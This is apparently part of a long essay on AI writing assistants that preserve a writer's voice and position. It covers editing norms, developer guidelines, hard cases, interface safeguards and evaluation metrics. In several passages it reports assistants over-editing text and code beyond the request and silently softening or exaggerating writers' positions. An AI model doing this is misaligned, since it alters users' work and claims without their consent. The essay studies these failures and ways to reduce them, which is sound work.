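The decorator comparison has a weakness. If you ask someone to paint the hall, you expect them to fill the cracks first, even if you didn't mention them. Good editors likewise fix problems the author didn't list, including some of tone or caution. For example, a condolence letter can sound breezy by accident, or a sentence can have four hedges where the writer needs one.

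So a request does imply permission for some changes the writer didn't list. A reasonable limit is to make such a change only if nearly any writer would say "of course" on seeing it. Correcting "their" is acceptable by that standard even when the writer asked only for a shorter letter. Reducing four hedges to one is usually acceptable when the writer has asked for concision, as long as the remaining hedge expresses the same doubt. Cutting the last hedge is not, for the reasons given earlier about what only the author knows.

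Tone is harder to judge because whether it is a fault depends on the writer's purpose. Sarcasm would spoil a letter that asks a landlord for a favour, but it might be the point of a letter to a landlord who has ignored six earlier ones. The more an assistant has to guess about the writer's purpose, the stronger the case for asking. This objection therefore defeats the default only for changes that are obviously welcome.

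Writers may also want a new voice. A nervous applicant may want to sound bolder, and a researcher may want to stop sounding like a grant proposal when writing to neighbours. An assistant that matched everything to a person's old texts would preserve habits they were trying to lose. When a writer asks for a different voice, the assistant can change it, but only in the ways the writer requested. "Make this more formal" allows the assistant to replace "kids" with "children", but not to turn opposition to a closure into a call for reconsideration.

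The argument gives the least guidance when a user asks only to "improve this", because the request could mean any kind of change. A cautious assistant would correct and clarify the draft, then list the larger changes it could make. Some users will find that timid, but they can then ask for the larger changes. If the assistant makes those changes first, the writer may never work out what was lost from the original.

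### How human editors handle it

Professional editors have long faced the same temptation to improve what nobody asked them to improve, and their main safeguard is to agree the depth of the edit in advance. In *The Copyeditor's Handbook* (2019), a standard American guide, Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz distinguish three levels, which differ roughly as follows:

| Level | Errors of grammar and usage | Wordy or tangled passages | Facts that look wrong |
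|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Correct the indisputable ones | Point out the worst, without revising them | Query them |
| Medium | Correct them | Point them out and suggest revisions | Check standard references and query them |
| Heavy | Correct them and smooth clumsy usage | Rewrite them | Verify and revise them |

Editors query doubtful facts even in a light edit. The levels of editing differ in how much the editor may fix without asking. A heavy edit allows rewriting, so professional practice doesn't treat an author's wording as untouchable. But someone chooses the level beforehand, and the author normally reviews the result.

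Editors Canada, a national association of editors, divides the work differently in its *Professional Editorial Standards*. It lists four kinds: structural editing (which concerns content and organisation), stylistic editing, copy editing and proofreading. It expects proofreaders not to do the other three without authorisation. This professional duty is very close to the premise about permission.

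Editors use author queries to raise anything outside the agreed level of editing. In a useful query, the editor identifies the problem, gives the evidence and proposes wording, so the author can answer in a word or two. Beside "the saving is probably small", an editor might write: "The council's summary budget gives £9,000 a year. Change to 'only £9,000 a year'?" Just writing "Are you sure?" would give the author more work and no information. If the author wants to keep the original, they can mark it "stet", Latin for "let it stand".

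Editors make routine corrections without comment, because an author who has to approve two hundred commas may stop reading before reaching an important question. The same would happen with an assistant that asked about every contraction.

Human editing is an imperfect guide for AI assistants. A copyeditor usually works for a publisher, which has its own interest in house style and in avoiding libel suits, and can insist on changes the author dislikes. An assistant in a chat window generally works for the writer alone, so it has less reason to impose a standard. The writer may also have less time for questions. An author may spend a week answering a copyeditor's queries about a book, but a parent who wants to send a letter before the school run will probably answer only one or two.

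### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. In Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of their examples, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally.

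Two of their coding examples amount to rules about author queries. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user mentioned, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. In the library letter, that would mean fixing "their" and mentioning any doubt about the sums, but leaving them to the parent.

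The essay example is about preserving content and doesn't mention voice, so an assistant could keep every point in an essay and still replace how it sounds. Voice might fall under what Askell and colleagues call background desiderata, the unstated standards that a user might not think to mention even if asked about their goals. Their example is a programmer who wants the code to stay in the same language. Most writers would presumably expect to keep sounding like themselves, but that is an inference from the document.

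They also generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and reserve rules for cases such as when mistakes would do serious harm or judgement isn't reliable enough. Changing the tone of a letter rarely does serious harm, but models have repeatedly misjudged how much of a draft to change. A default that the writer can override is a reasonable compromise between a strict rule and the model's judgement.

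The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) comes closer to a rule. When someone asks an assistant to transform a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, the assistant "should not change any aspects of the text" that the person didn't ask it to change. In a conversation, it may tell the user that other changes are warranted. Users can lift this default, but only explicitly, so the assistant shouldn't infer from context that they want it lifted.

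The accompanying example is a short program meant to find the smallest number in a list. The user asks only for labels for the type of data each part handles. The program has a probable bug: it starts its search from zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels, leave the bug in place and describe it. If another program will use the output directly, the assistant should leave the bug and add no comment. This second rule would be uncomfortable for prose, because an "improve" button that returned only the finished text would have to leave a false claim unflagged. That is a good reason to give such a button a place for queries.

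It's unclear how far these instructions reach, because "improve my letter" isn't clearly a transformation in the same sense as "translate my letter", and OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind a request, not just its literal wording. When the intent is unclear, OpenAI tells them to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question, and to assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. That assumption works well for spelling but less well for voice, because a voice consists largely of the ways a writer departs from the average.

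OpenAI's guidance on sycophancy, meaning flattery or automatic agreement, helps distinguish preserving a text from praising it. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. In the recommended reply, the assistant compliments the casual language, points out that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and asks whether that was intentional. The guidance treats a reply that offers only praise as a failure. An assistant can likewise leave a weak argument unchanged and tell the writer that it's weak.

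The Model Spec's guidance on following instructions, sycophancy, style and transforming text doesn't include an instruction to preserve a writer's voice. The nearest equivalent is for speech, where a user's request for a different accent shouldn't lead the assistant to also change the content, style or vocabulary of its answer. The summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but doesn't mention editing or voice.

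Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are evidence of what the developers are aiming for. They broadly support the argument for constraints on silent changes to content, but leave voice to the model's judgment.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a columnist asks an assistant to tighten an op-ed that says the council has cut library spending by 80% since 2010, but the accounts the columnist attached show a cut of 38%. The assistant should tighten the prose, leave "80%" in place, and add a note above the column that gives both figures and offers a corrected sentence. The columnist may have meant something narrower, such as spending on new books, in which case 38% would be the wrong correction. Other sentences may also depend on the figure, such as a claim that the cuts are the deepest in the county, and only the columnist can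 decide how to change the argument if the figure is wrong. If the columnist replies that 80% is wrong but reads better, readers' interest in accuracy should come first, and the assistant should decline to help with that claim, though it still has no reason to soften the column's opposition to the cuts.

A writer might ask an assistant to check the spelling in a furious resignation letter that includes the line "nine years, and you treated me like the furniture". The assistant should leave that line alone, as it may be the most honest in the letter. But the writer won't be able to take the letter back and may need a reference, so the assistant can correct the spelling, briefly mention these risks, and offer a calmer version.

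OpenAI's guidelines suggest a stronger intervention in a related case. A user who plans to quit the next day asks for a professional resignation letter that conveys how tired they are of missing out on promotions. In the recommended reply, the assistant pauses before drafting the letter because the user said earlier that they want a stable income and are saving for a home. If the user had already written the letter, it would be hard to justify withholding spelling corrections to give career advice, especially since the assistant can provide both at once.

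The reply that OpenAI rejects in that example has another fault, which OpenAI's comments don't mention. It offers a letter that "communicates gratitude" and says the user has "felt limited in advancement opportunities". But the user didn't express any gratitude, and being tired of missing out on promotions is a sharper complaint than feeling limited. The user asked for a professional tone, and the assistant weakened the complaint in providing it.

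A student's essay is different because the student can't authorise every kind of edit. A teacher reads the essay as evidence of what the student can do, so a rewrite would mislead the teacher even if the student had approved every word. Editors Canada's guidelines on student texts therefore require the student to get the instructor's permission before an editor starts work. An assistant usually can't check what the instructor allows, so it does better to explain problems than to fix them unless it has reason to think a rewrite is acceptable. For example, it could point out that the second paragraph treats cost as decisive while the fourth dismisses it, and let the student resolve the contradiction. A school that supplies the assistant can set the limit itself. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar example, in which a maths tutoring program continues to give hints after a pupil tells it to ignore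 its instructions and solve the problem.

Whether to correct a second-language student's grammar depends on what the essay is for. Correcting it may be harmless in a history course, but in a language course the teacher is also marking the grammar. In either case, preserving the student's voice protects both the writer and the reader.

For a poem in dialect, the usual corrections would do nothing but damage. Take these invented lines:

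> We was down the rec till the lamps come on
> and nobody never called us in.

A grammar checker might object to "was", "come" and the double negative, but together these dialect forms leave little doubt that the poet chose them. An assistant asked to proofread should correct "lapms" if it finds it and leave the grammar alone. If a later verse has "we were", the poet may have slipped into standard English, or may want the speaker to sound older and further from home by the end. Changing it to "we was" for consistency would be as presumptuous as standardising the whole poem. The assistant should ask instead, and the question at the end of the haiku example is a good model. The only objection to the default with much force here is that the poet might want a different voice, and the poet can say so.

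Finally, suppose a scientist asks for help with the English in an abstract that ends "our results prove that the drug prevents relapse". The methods section describes 60 patients who chose whether to take the drug. Those who took it may have been healthier to begin with, so the study can't establish that the drug prevents relapse. If the assistant corrected only the grammar, it would help an overclaim reach doctors and patients. If it changed the ending to "may be associated with fewer relapses" without telling the scientist, it would be altering a scientific conclusion when asked only to edit the English. It could also be wrong, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes was about claims in computer science papers.

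The assistant should therefore leave the sentence unchanged and attach a query that quotes the relevant line from the methods and suggests "patients who took the drug had fewer relapses". This query should come before any comments on commas. If the paper reports a randomised trial later on, the scientist can point to it and keep the claim. If they have no such evidence and ask for the sentence to sound even stronger, the assistant should refuse, because the author's right to decide what the paper claims doesn't include a right to help with misleading its readers.

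## How voice preservation can be specified and built

An assistant that preserves voice and position by default still has to decide what to do with a particular comma, contraction or "probably". The table below proposes a specification for these decisions. It follows from the argument for constraints, and no experiment has tested it.

"Change freely" means making the edit without comment. "Propose" means leaving the draft unchanged and showing alternative wording beside it. "Ask" means putting a question to the writer when the right edit depends on something only they know. "Leave alone" means making no change and suggesting none, although the assistant can still mention a serious problem in a note outside the text.

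| Request | Spelling | Sentence structure | Register | Hedges | Position | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | Change freely | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Ask |
| Tighten | Change freely | Change freely | Leave alone | Propose | Leave alone | Ask |
| Improve | Change freely | Change freely | Propose | Propose | Leave alone | Ask |
| Rewrite | Change freely | Change freely | Ask | Leave alone | Leave alone | Ask |
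| Draft from notes | Change freely | Change freely | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Spelling here includes clear errors of grammar and punctuation, but not dialect. The hedges column covers how sure the text sounds, so reducing four hedges to one that expresses the same doubt counts as a change of sentence structure. Permission to change sentence structure applies only to sentences that are wordy or hard to follow. The assistant asks about facts only when something looks wrong or is missing.

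A request to "rewrite" gives the assistant less freedom to change hedges than a request to "improve", because a person who wants new wording for the same meaning presumably wants the same degree of certainty. But the request doesn't specify how the new version should sound, so the assistant has to ask about register. An explicit instruction, such as a request for more formal wording, overrides only the cell it concerns.

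If the parent asked the assistant to proofread the library letter, it would change only "their" to "they're". If asked to tighten the letter, it could also shorten the last clause to "they'll lose more in goodwill". In a comment beside the letter, it could suggest cutting "as far as I can tell" if the parent has checked the accounts. If asked to improve the letter, it could also offer a version that replaces "kids" with "children".

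For a rewrite, the assistant would ask how formal the letter should be. If the parent wanted to keep it chatty, the result might be:

> My kids learnt to read at the Mill Road library, and I don't think the council should close it. From what I can see, the saving is probably small, and the council will lose more than that in goodwill.

Notes reading "against closure, kids read there, small saving" leave more for the assistant to guess. It could ask its most important questions in one message: "Do you want the council to drop the closure altogether, and have you seen a figure for the saving?" If the parent doesn't answer, the assistant can stay close to the wording of the notes and list its guesses under the draft. The polished letter breaks the specification under all four requests that start from a finished draft, because it weakens the parent's position when the parent didn't ask for that.

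### Warning writers and instructing models

The easiest safeguard would be to warn writers and rely on them to catch unwanted changes. Röttger and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study with 669 writers. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Some notices described the two effects that writers in the main study had minded least, seeming clearer and more relevant. Others described the two they had minded most, seeming more extreme and less open to changing their views. A third version listed all four effects, and a control group saw no notice.

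The notices made no reliable difference. Without a notice, writers edited the AI's paragraph 23.1% of the time and strictly preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect. But a small effect wouldn't make a good safeguard when writers leave more than three-quarters of the paragraphs unedited.

Developers could instead instruct the model not to distort the writer's position. In another study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the prompt, giving this instruction and explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. AI assistance raised perceived extremity by 7.4 points without the added text and 6.2 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

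The model in this study had only the writer's bullet points, which didn't show how strongly the writer would have argued the case in a full draft. An instruction to preserve a position may work better when the model has the writer's finished draft to compare with its own. Even then it may only partly succeed, as in van Nuenen's experiment, where the voice-preserving prompt reduced the average change in style by 32%.

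A more specific instruction could help. A writer who wants a shorter letter might type, "Cut unnecessary words. Keep my contractions and every 'I'. Don't make me sound more or less sure, and don't change what I'm asking for. List anything else you'd change underneath." The writer can then check the edit against each part of the instruction. Claude's Word add-in has a settings field for instructions that apply to every conversation, so a writer would need to enter such a rule only once. Anthropic's own examples for the field are "use formal tone" and "follow APA citation style", but "use formal tone" would override the writer's usual register in every document.

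### Choosing the least distorting draft

In the same study, Röttger and colleagues also tried generating several paragraphs and selecting one. This requires predicting how readers will see a text, so they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the ratings from their main study to make two reward models. The paragraph model learned to predict how readers would rate a paragraph's position, from 0 (against) to 100 (for). The bullet model learned to predict, from a writer's bullet points alone, how readers would rate the paragraph the writer would have written.

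When a new writer supplied bullet points, the system worked as follows:

1. The assigned AI model generated ten candidate paragraphs, in two sets of five.
2. The paragraph model predicted a rating, *s*, for each candidate.
3. The bullet model predicted a rating, *t*, for the writer's own paragraph.
4. The program calculated how much more extreme each candidate would seem than the writer's own text: *δ* = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|.
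5. It multiplied the size of *δ* by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was not, then chose the candidate with the lowest result.

The weights reflect how many writers in the main study had objected to seeming more extreme and to seeming more moderate. Suppose the bullet model predicts that a writer's own paragraph would score 20, which is 30 points from the middle. With three of the ten candidates, in an invented example, the calculation would be:

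| Candidate | Predicted rating | *δ* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 15 | +5 | 3.4 |
| C | 27 | −7 | 3.1 |

The program would choose C, although B is closer to the writer's position, because it penalises exaggeration more than moderation. The formula also ignores which side a paragraph argues for. An opposing paragraph rated 80 would have no penalty, because it would be as far from the middle as the writer's own. That is unlikely to matter when the model is working from one-sided bullet points, but a program that edited finished letters would need to check the side separately.

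Selection reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, even though the bullet model's predictions were off by an average of 9.3 points. This is possible because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out across many writers. The choice could still be wrong for an individual writer.

The drawback, as mentioned earlier, was that writers preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases rather than 58.9%. Writers could also rate the two equally, so this doesn't mean that most preferred their own. Three gains that writers liked were also smaller than without selection: confidence by 27.3%, clarity by 26.9% and apparent knowledge by 16.7%.

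The more closely a quality correlated with extremity in readers' ratings, the more of the AI's effect on it disappeared (a correlation of 0.72). If muddled paragraphs tend to seem moderate, a program looking for a less extreme paragraph will sometimes pick a less clear one, and this program had only ten paragraphs to choose from and didn't consider clarity. Röttger and colleagues think the trade-off may be hard to resolve fully. However, a developer could generate more candidates and require a minimum level of clarity before comparing their positions, which the study didn't test.

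### Teaching a model the writer's voice

A more ambitious approach gives the model examples of how the writer sounds. The simplest version uses a short profile. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a profile listing five characteristics of the writer's style, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, partly restored the feeling of ownership. The researchers also propose a "hold my voice" setting for strict matching and a looser one for writers who want to explore alternatives.

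A model can also work from the samples themselves. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this with writing by 400 ordinary authors of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. They gave each of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five samples by an author and a summary of another text by the same person, and had it write that text from the summary. The researchers then used programs trained to recognise authors to test whether the result could pass as the author's work.

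The models partly succeeded with news and email but did poorly with blogs and forum posts, where they tended to use a generic tone. Supplying more samples helped little. The models are no longer current, but the pattern is discouraging for someone like the parent, whose chatty letter is more like a forum post than a news report.

A model can imitate an author much better after training on that author's books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared a passage by a person with one by a model, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

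When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the 28 expert readers, who were trained writers, strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the AI's passage were 0.16 times their odds of choosing the person's for style, and 0.13 times for quality. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The ratios rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, so an expert would choose the AI's passage about 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. The 516 general readers favoured the fine-tuned models even more strongly. Training a model on one author and generating text with it cost a median of $81.

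In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon explains that a model given a short prompt has to guess at an author's voice, while one fine-tuned on the author's books learns their recurring rhythms and word choices. The fine-tuned models still struggled to imitate Tony Tulathimutte, which Dhillon attributes partly to his small number of books and partly to his transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone. The second reason may matter more, because the study found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and readers' preferences.

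The result doesn't show that a model could learn the parent's voice. Even the least prolific novelist supplies far more finished prose than most people have, and the fine-tuned models only had to beat other imitators, not the novelists. A collection of someone's emails might be enough, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test that.

More fundamentally, all these tests asked for new text, and imitating a voice in new text is a different task from leaving existing text alone. A model could imitate the parent perfectly and still replace "My kids learnt to read there" with "My kids love that place", which sounds like them but leaves out their best evidence. An assistant that knows nothing about the parent's voice can preserve it by not changing the sentence, so proofreading needs no writing sample. Imitation becomes useful when the assistant has to supply wording, as in a rewrite or a draft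 from notes, but even then it doesn't protect the author's hedges or position.

Commercial products don't always separate these tasks. Grammarly's *Introducing voice features* describes a profile of the user's writing style and a "Rewrite in my voice" command that applies that style to highlighted text. For a separate custom voice, Grammarly asks for a sample of at least 200 words. These features could help someone make a stiff draft sound more like them, but if the highlighted text is already in their own words, the command replaces those words with an imitation of their style.

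Google uses "style" in yet another sense. Its "Match writing style" feature for Google Docs, announced in April 2026, keeps the tone consistent across a document however many people are working on it (Google, 2026). That suits a company report, but it would remove the differences between five parents' voices in a joint letter.

### Limiting what an edit can touch

A program can enforce some of the specification without relying on the model to follow instructions. If a writer selects one sentence and the program replaces only that sentence, the rest of the text can't change. Anthropic describes Claude's Word add-in as working this way when the user selects a passage. This protects only the text outside the selection, so a writer who selects the whole document gets no protection.

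Separate commands also help because they make the scope of the request clear. Apple's writing tools for the Mac have separate "Proofread" and "Rewrite" commands. "Proofread" underlines and explains every change and lets the user return to the original. The parent who wants "their" corrected can choose "Proofread" instead of relying on the program to interpret "fix this" narrowly.

An assistant can also leave the text untouched and attach comments to it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared this with an ordinary chat window. Twenty-two people used Microsoft Word to revise four average-quality essays by other writers, spending up to eight minutes on each. The AI's feedback appeared either as short comments beside the relevant words or in a chat panel, often as a rewritten passage to copy.

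When asked to fix grammar, word choice and style, people changed 6.8% of the document with comments and 22.5% with chat. Each paste averaged 35 words with comments and 199 with chat. With chat, changes also spread to surrounding text that didn't need them, which the researchers call a "splatter" effect. One participant admitted they had "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" from the chat and read it over afterwards.

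Participants felt more in control with comments than with chat, and more like the main contributor. They also found the work much harder, rating its mental demand at 80.7 out of 100 compared with 51.8 for chat. When asked to improve the argument and organisation, they didn't change a reliably different share of the document with one interface than with the other. Comments therefore seem best suited to light edits. However, participants were revising strangers' essays, so they had no voice of their own to protect. People might accept the extra effort more readily for a text they cared about.

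Short suggestions are a compromise between comments and full rewrites. In the editor that Zhang and colleagues built, the AI offered at most one sentence, only when the writer asked, and showed it in grey until the writer accepted it. Zhang and colleagues recommend all three features, but every assisted writer had them, so the study can't show whether any of them helped. Writers still took about 30% of their text from the AI. The experiments with autocomplete showed that even short suggestions can influence what people write about.

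### Showing changes, and getting writers to look

When an assistant does change the text, tracked changes are easier to check if they mark only the words that differ, not whole sentences.

In *Copilot in Word*, Hendrich (2026) announced word-level tracking and comments anchored to the text for a preview version of Microsoft's assistant. One sample prompt for clarifying vague words includes the instruction "don't rewrite whole sentences unless necessary", which is close to the "tighten" row of the specification.

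The safeguards depend on the version and the settings. According to Microsoft's support page *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot changes the document directly, and Word tracks those changes only if tracking is already on. The page lists adding comments and turning on tracking as things Copilot can't do, so it presumably describes a different version from the one Hendrich announced. Copilot may also delete a comment when editing the paragraph it's attached to, according to the page, which could remove a question before the writer has answered it.

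Other systems require approval before an edit takes effect. In Google Docs, only the user can see Gemini's suggested edits until they approve them. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a research tool that shows the original beside the marked changes and applies the changes only after the author confirms them. The author can revise the AI's wording before confirming, and the tool keeps every accepted version so the author can return to an earlier one.

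But people can approve changes without reading them carefully. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students in a data science course write short research proposals, then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving their text. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source.

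Separate buttons for each edit, like those for tracked changes, evidently don't make people evaluate each one. In a group of students who had to accept or reject eight suggestions separately, 30.8% accepted all eight, almost the same as the 32.3% in another group who chose a single option to accept everything. The students who accepted all eight one by one took a median of 53 seconds, less than seven seconds per suggestion.

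A third group had to write a brief reason for every decision. The 64 students in this group accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among the 65 students who only had to click. They accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% against 81%), so the requirement didn't simply make them reject more. This is the most encouraging result for any of the safeguards here. However, the flaws concerned research methods and structure, and edits that weaken an author's position might be harder to catch. Many of the reasons were also perfunctory. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, so they made the right decision but didn't show that they had found the flaw.

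Writing a reason for every comma change would be impractical. The specification suggests that the assistant can make spelling corrections as tracked changes that the parent needn't study, and require a response only for changes to hedges, register and facts. In most letters, that would mean one or two questions.

A tool could also require a more useful response from the writer than a reason for clicking "accept". *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes judging writing tools by their amplification ratio, the amount of information in the system's output divided by the amount in the user's input. A chatbot that writes a whole essay from a one-line prompt and a grammar checker that needs only a click both have high ratios. The paper proposes designing tools with a low ratio, so that the writer has to contribute something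 before the text changes.

For the library letter, the assistant could highlight "probably small", ask whether the parent knows the figure, and leave the sentence unchanged until the parent types it in.

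## How voice preservation can be tested

A test has to measure both whether the assistant made the requested change and whether it changed anything else. Returning the library letter untouched would preserve all of the parent's voice but leave "their" uncorrected, while rewriting it completely could remove both the error and the voice.

Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) in other areas already score the requested change separately from the preservation of everything else. *WordInferBench* (2026) does this for edits to Word documents, and a document passes its preservation check only if the scoring program finds no difference outside the target. *SpeechEditBench*, which covers edits to recorded speech, adds a joint score for edits that make the requested change and preserve the rest.

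Separate averages for error correction and voice preservation can mislead without a joint score that counts the texts in which the assistant did both. Suppose an assistant corrects the errors in 50 of 100 letters and preserves the voice in 50. If these are the same 50 letters, half the writers got what they wanted. If the assistant preserved the voice only in the letters it failed to correct, none of them did.

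### Precision, recall and the F0.5 score

Researchers who build grammar correctors compare a program's changes with a human corrector's. They usually combine precision (*P*), the share of the program's changes that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of errors it finds:

F0.5 = (1.25 × *P* × *R*) / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall, so it suits minimal editing.

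Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on sentences by students and learners of English. With a plain instruction to fix grammar and spelling, one of the leading models had a precision of 57.63% and a recall of 51.11%:

(1.25 × 57.63 × 51.11) / (0.25 × 57.63 + 51.11) = 3,681.8 / 65.5 = 56.2

More than four in ten of the model's changes didn't match the human correction. When the instructions required minimal edits and banned paraphrasing, precision rose to 70.16% but recall fell to 30.74%, meaning the model missed more than two-thirds of the errors. The F0.5 score was almost unchanged at 55.8, but a score that weighted precision and recall equally would have dropped from 54.2 to 42.7. A test should report precision and recall as well as the combined score, because someone about to send a job application might prefer the version that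 catches more errors, while a poet might prefer the one that makes fewer unnecessary changes.

Better instructions can ease this trade-off. Karpo and Chernodub added examples and rules about what counts as an error. They also gave the model several sentences at once, which unexpectedly made it edit less. With their best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F0.5 of 78.32 on a different set of sentences, compared with 78.70 for the best single model trained specifically for the task.

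For voice, the main weakness of F0.5 is that it treats all unnecessary changes alike, so replacing "kids" with "children" lowers the score as much as deleting "don't". It also penalises good corrections that the human corrector didn't choose. Some measures avoid that problem by rating the corrected sentence without comparing it to a human version. But *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) warns that nobody yet knows how those measures respond to over-correction.

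### How much an edit changes

The simplest measure of an edit's size is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives the normalized edit distance:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *L*(*x*, *y*) / max(|*x*|, |*y*|)

If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the corrected library letter is one word substitution away from the draft, so *d* is 1/44, or 0.02. The polished letter is 40 word changes away, so *d* is 0.91.

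A messy draft needs more changes than a clean one, so a large distance isn't necessarily a fault. Excess distance allows for this by subtracting the size of the smallest correct edit:

*E* = *d*(draft, edit) − *d*(draft, smallest correct edit)

Zhu and colleagues used this measure in their September 2026 study of over-editing in code. Half of the bugs they planted could be fixed by editing a single token. In one case, changing one line would have passed all five of the program's tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and conversions that no test required.

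Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195 with a plain request to fix the program. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models that over-edited most improved most. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already over-edited little, barely changed.

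The measure also matched human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority agreed on which repair was more faithful, they chose the one with the lower excess 97% of the time.

Prose is harder to score than code because an edited letter can't be run to check that it still works. If an assistant deleted "don't" from the parent's first sentence and left "their" alone, its edit would be the same size as the correct one and have an excess of zero. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in code by measuring excess only for repairs that passed the tests. A test for prose would likewise need to check the meaning first.

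Prose also rarely has a single smallest correct edit. Researchers could have several human editors revise each draft and measure how far the assistant's edit goes beyond the closest of their versions. For some requests, the smallest edit is wrong because other parts of the text must change too. If the parent asked an assistant to insert a saving of £2 million, it would also have to change "probably small". *EditPropBench* (2026) tests this with scientific papers in which one changed fact affects later claims. The best system missed about 30% of the harder claims that needed updating.

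### Vocabulary and style

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far an edit changes the mix of words. If *p* and *q* are a word's shares of the two texts, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where the sums run over every word in either text. The result is 0 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share none. Abdulhai and colleagues found that students' revisions of their own essays mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

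The polished letter scores 0.71, but short texts tend to share few words, so this score can't be compared with the scores for essays. The measure also ignores word order, so swapping "perks" and "cons" in "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" would reverse the argument but score 0, the same as no change.

Measuring style requires other texts by the same author. A researcher can compute embeddings designed to capture style, then calculate how much closer to the author's other writing the draft was than the edit is:

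style loss = cos(draft, other texts) − cos(edit, other texts)

A test should subtract the edited version's similarity to the author's other writing from the draft's, because a letter to a council may not closely resemble the same person's emails even before editing. The choice of embedding model also matters. Baumler and colleagues chose the one that best identified authors in the kind of writing they were studying, though other models may do better on standard tests.

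Another test is to have a program match each edited text to its author and compare its success rate with chance, which is 1 in *N* for *N* possible authors. The result depends on the program. Van Nuenen's program could match very few rewrites to their sources, but *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports that embeddings still reflected literary authors' styles after models had rewritten their texts. A failed match may therefore mean only that the program couldn't detect a style that was still there.

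Using several recognition programs reduces that risk. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), a study of machine imitation, averages the results of six. It also reports the longest passage that a model copied, since copying an author is an easy way to sound like them. In a test of editing, however, long copied passages would count in the assistant's favour.

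### High similarity with the opposite meaning

Researchers often use embeddings to check whether an edit kept the meaning. Van Nuenen's rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the original stories, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. These scores are good evidence that the rewrites were about the same events, but they can't rule out a reversed conclusion.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a notice about research grants. In one version, more funding "may be available", and in another it "may very well be available". The two sentences had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness.

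Embeddings have the same difficulty with whole arguments. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed three embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. On one set of arguments, 39.7% of those the best model retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but the model then retrieved more off-topic arguments on another set.

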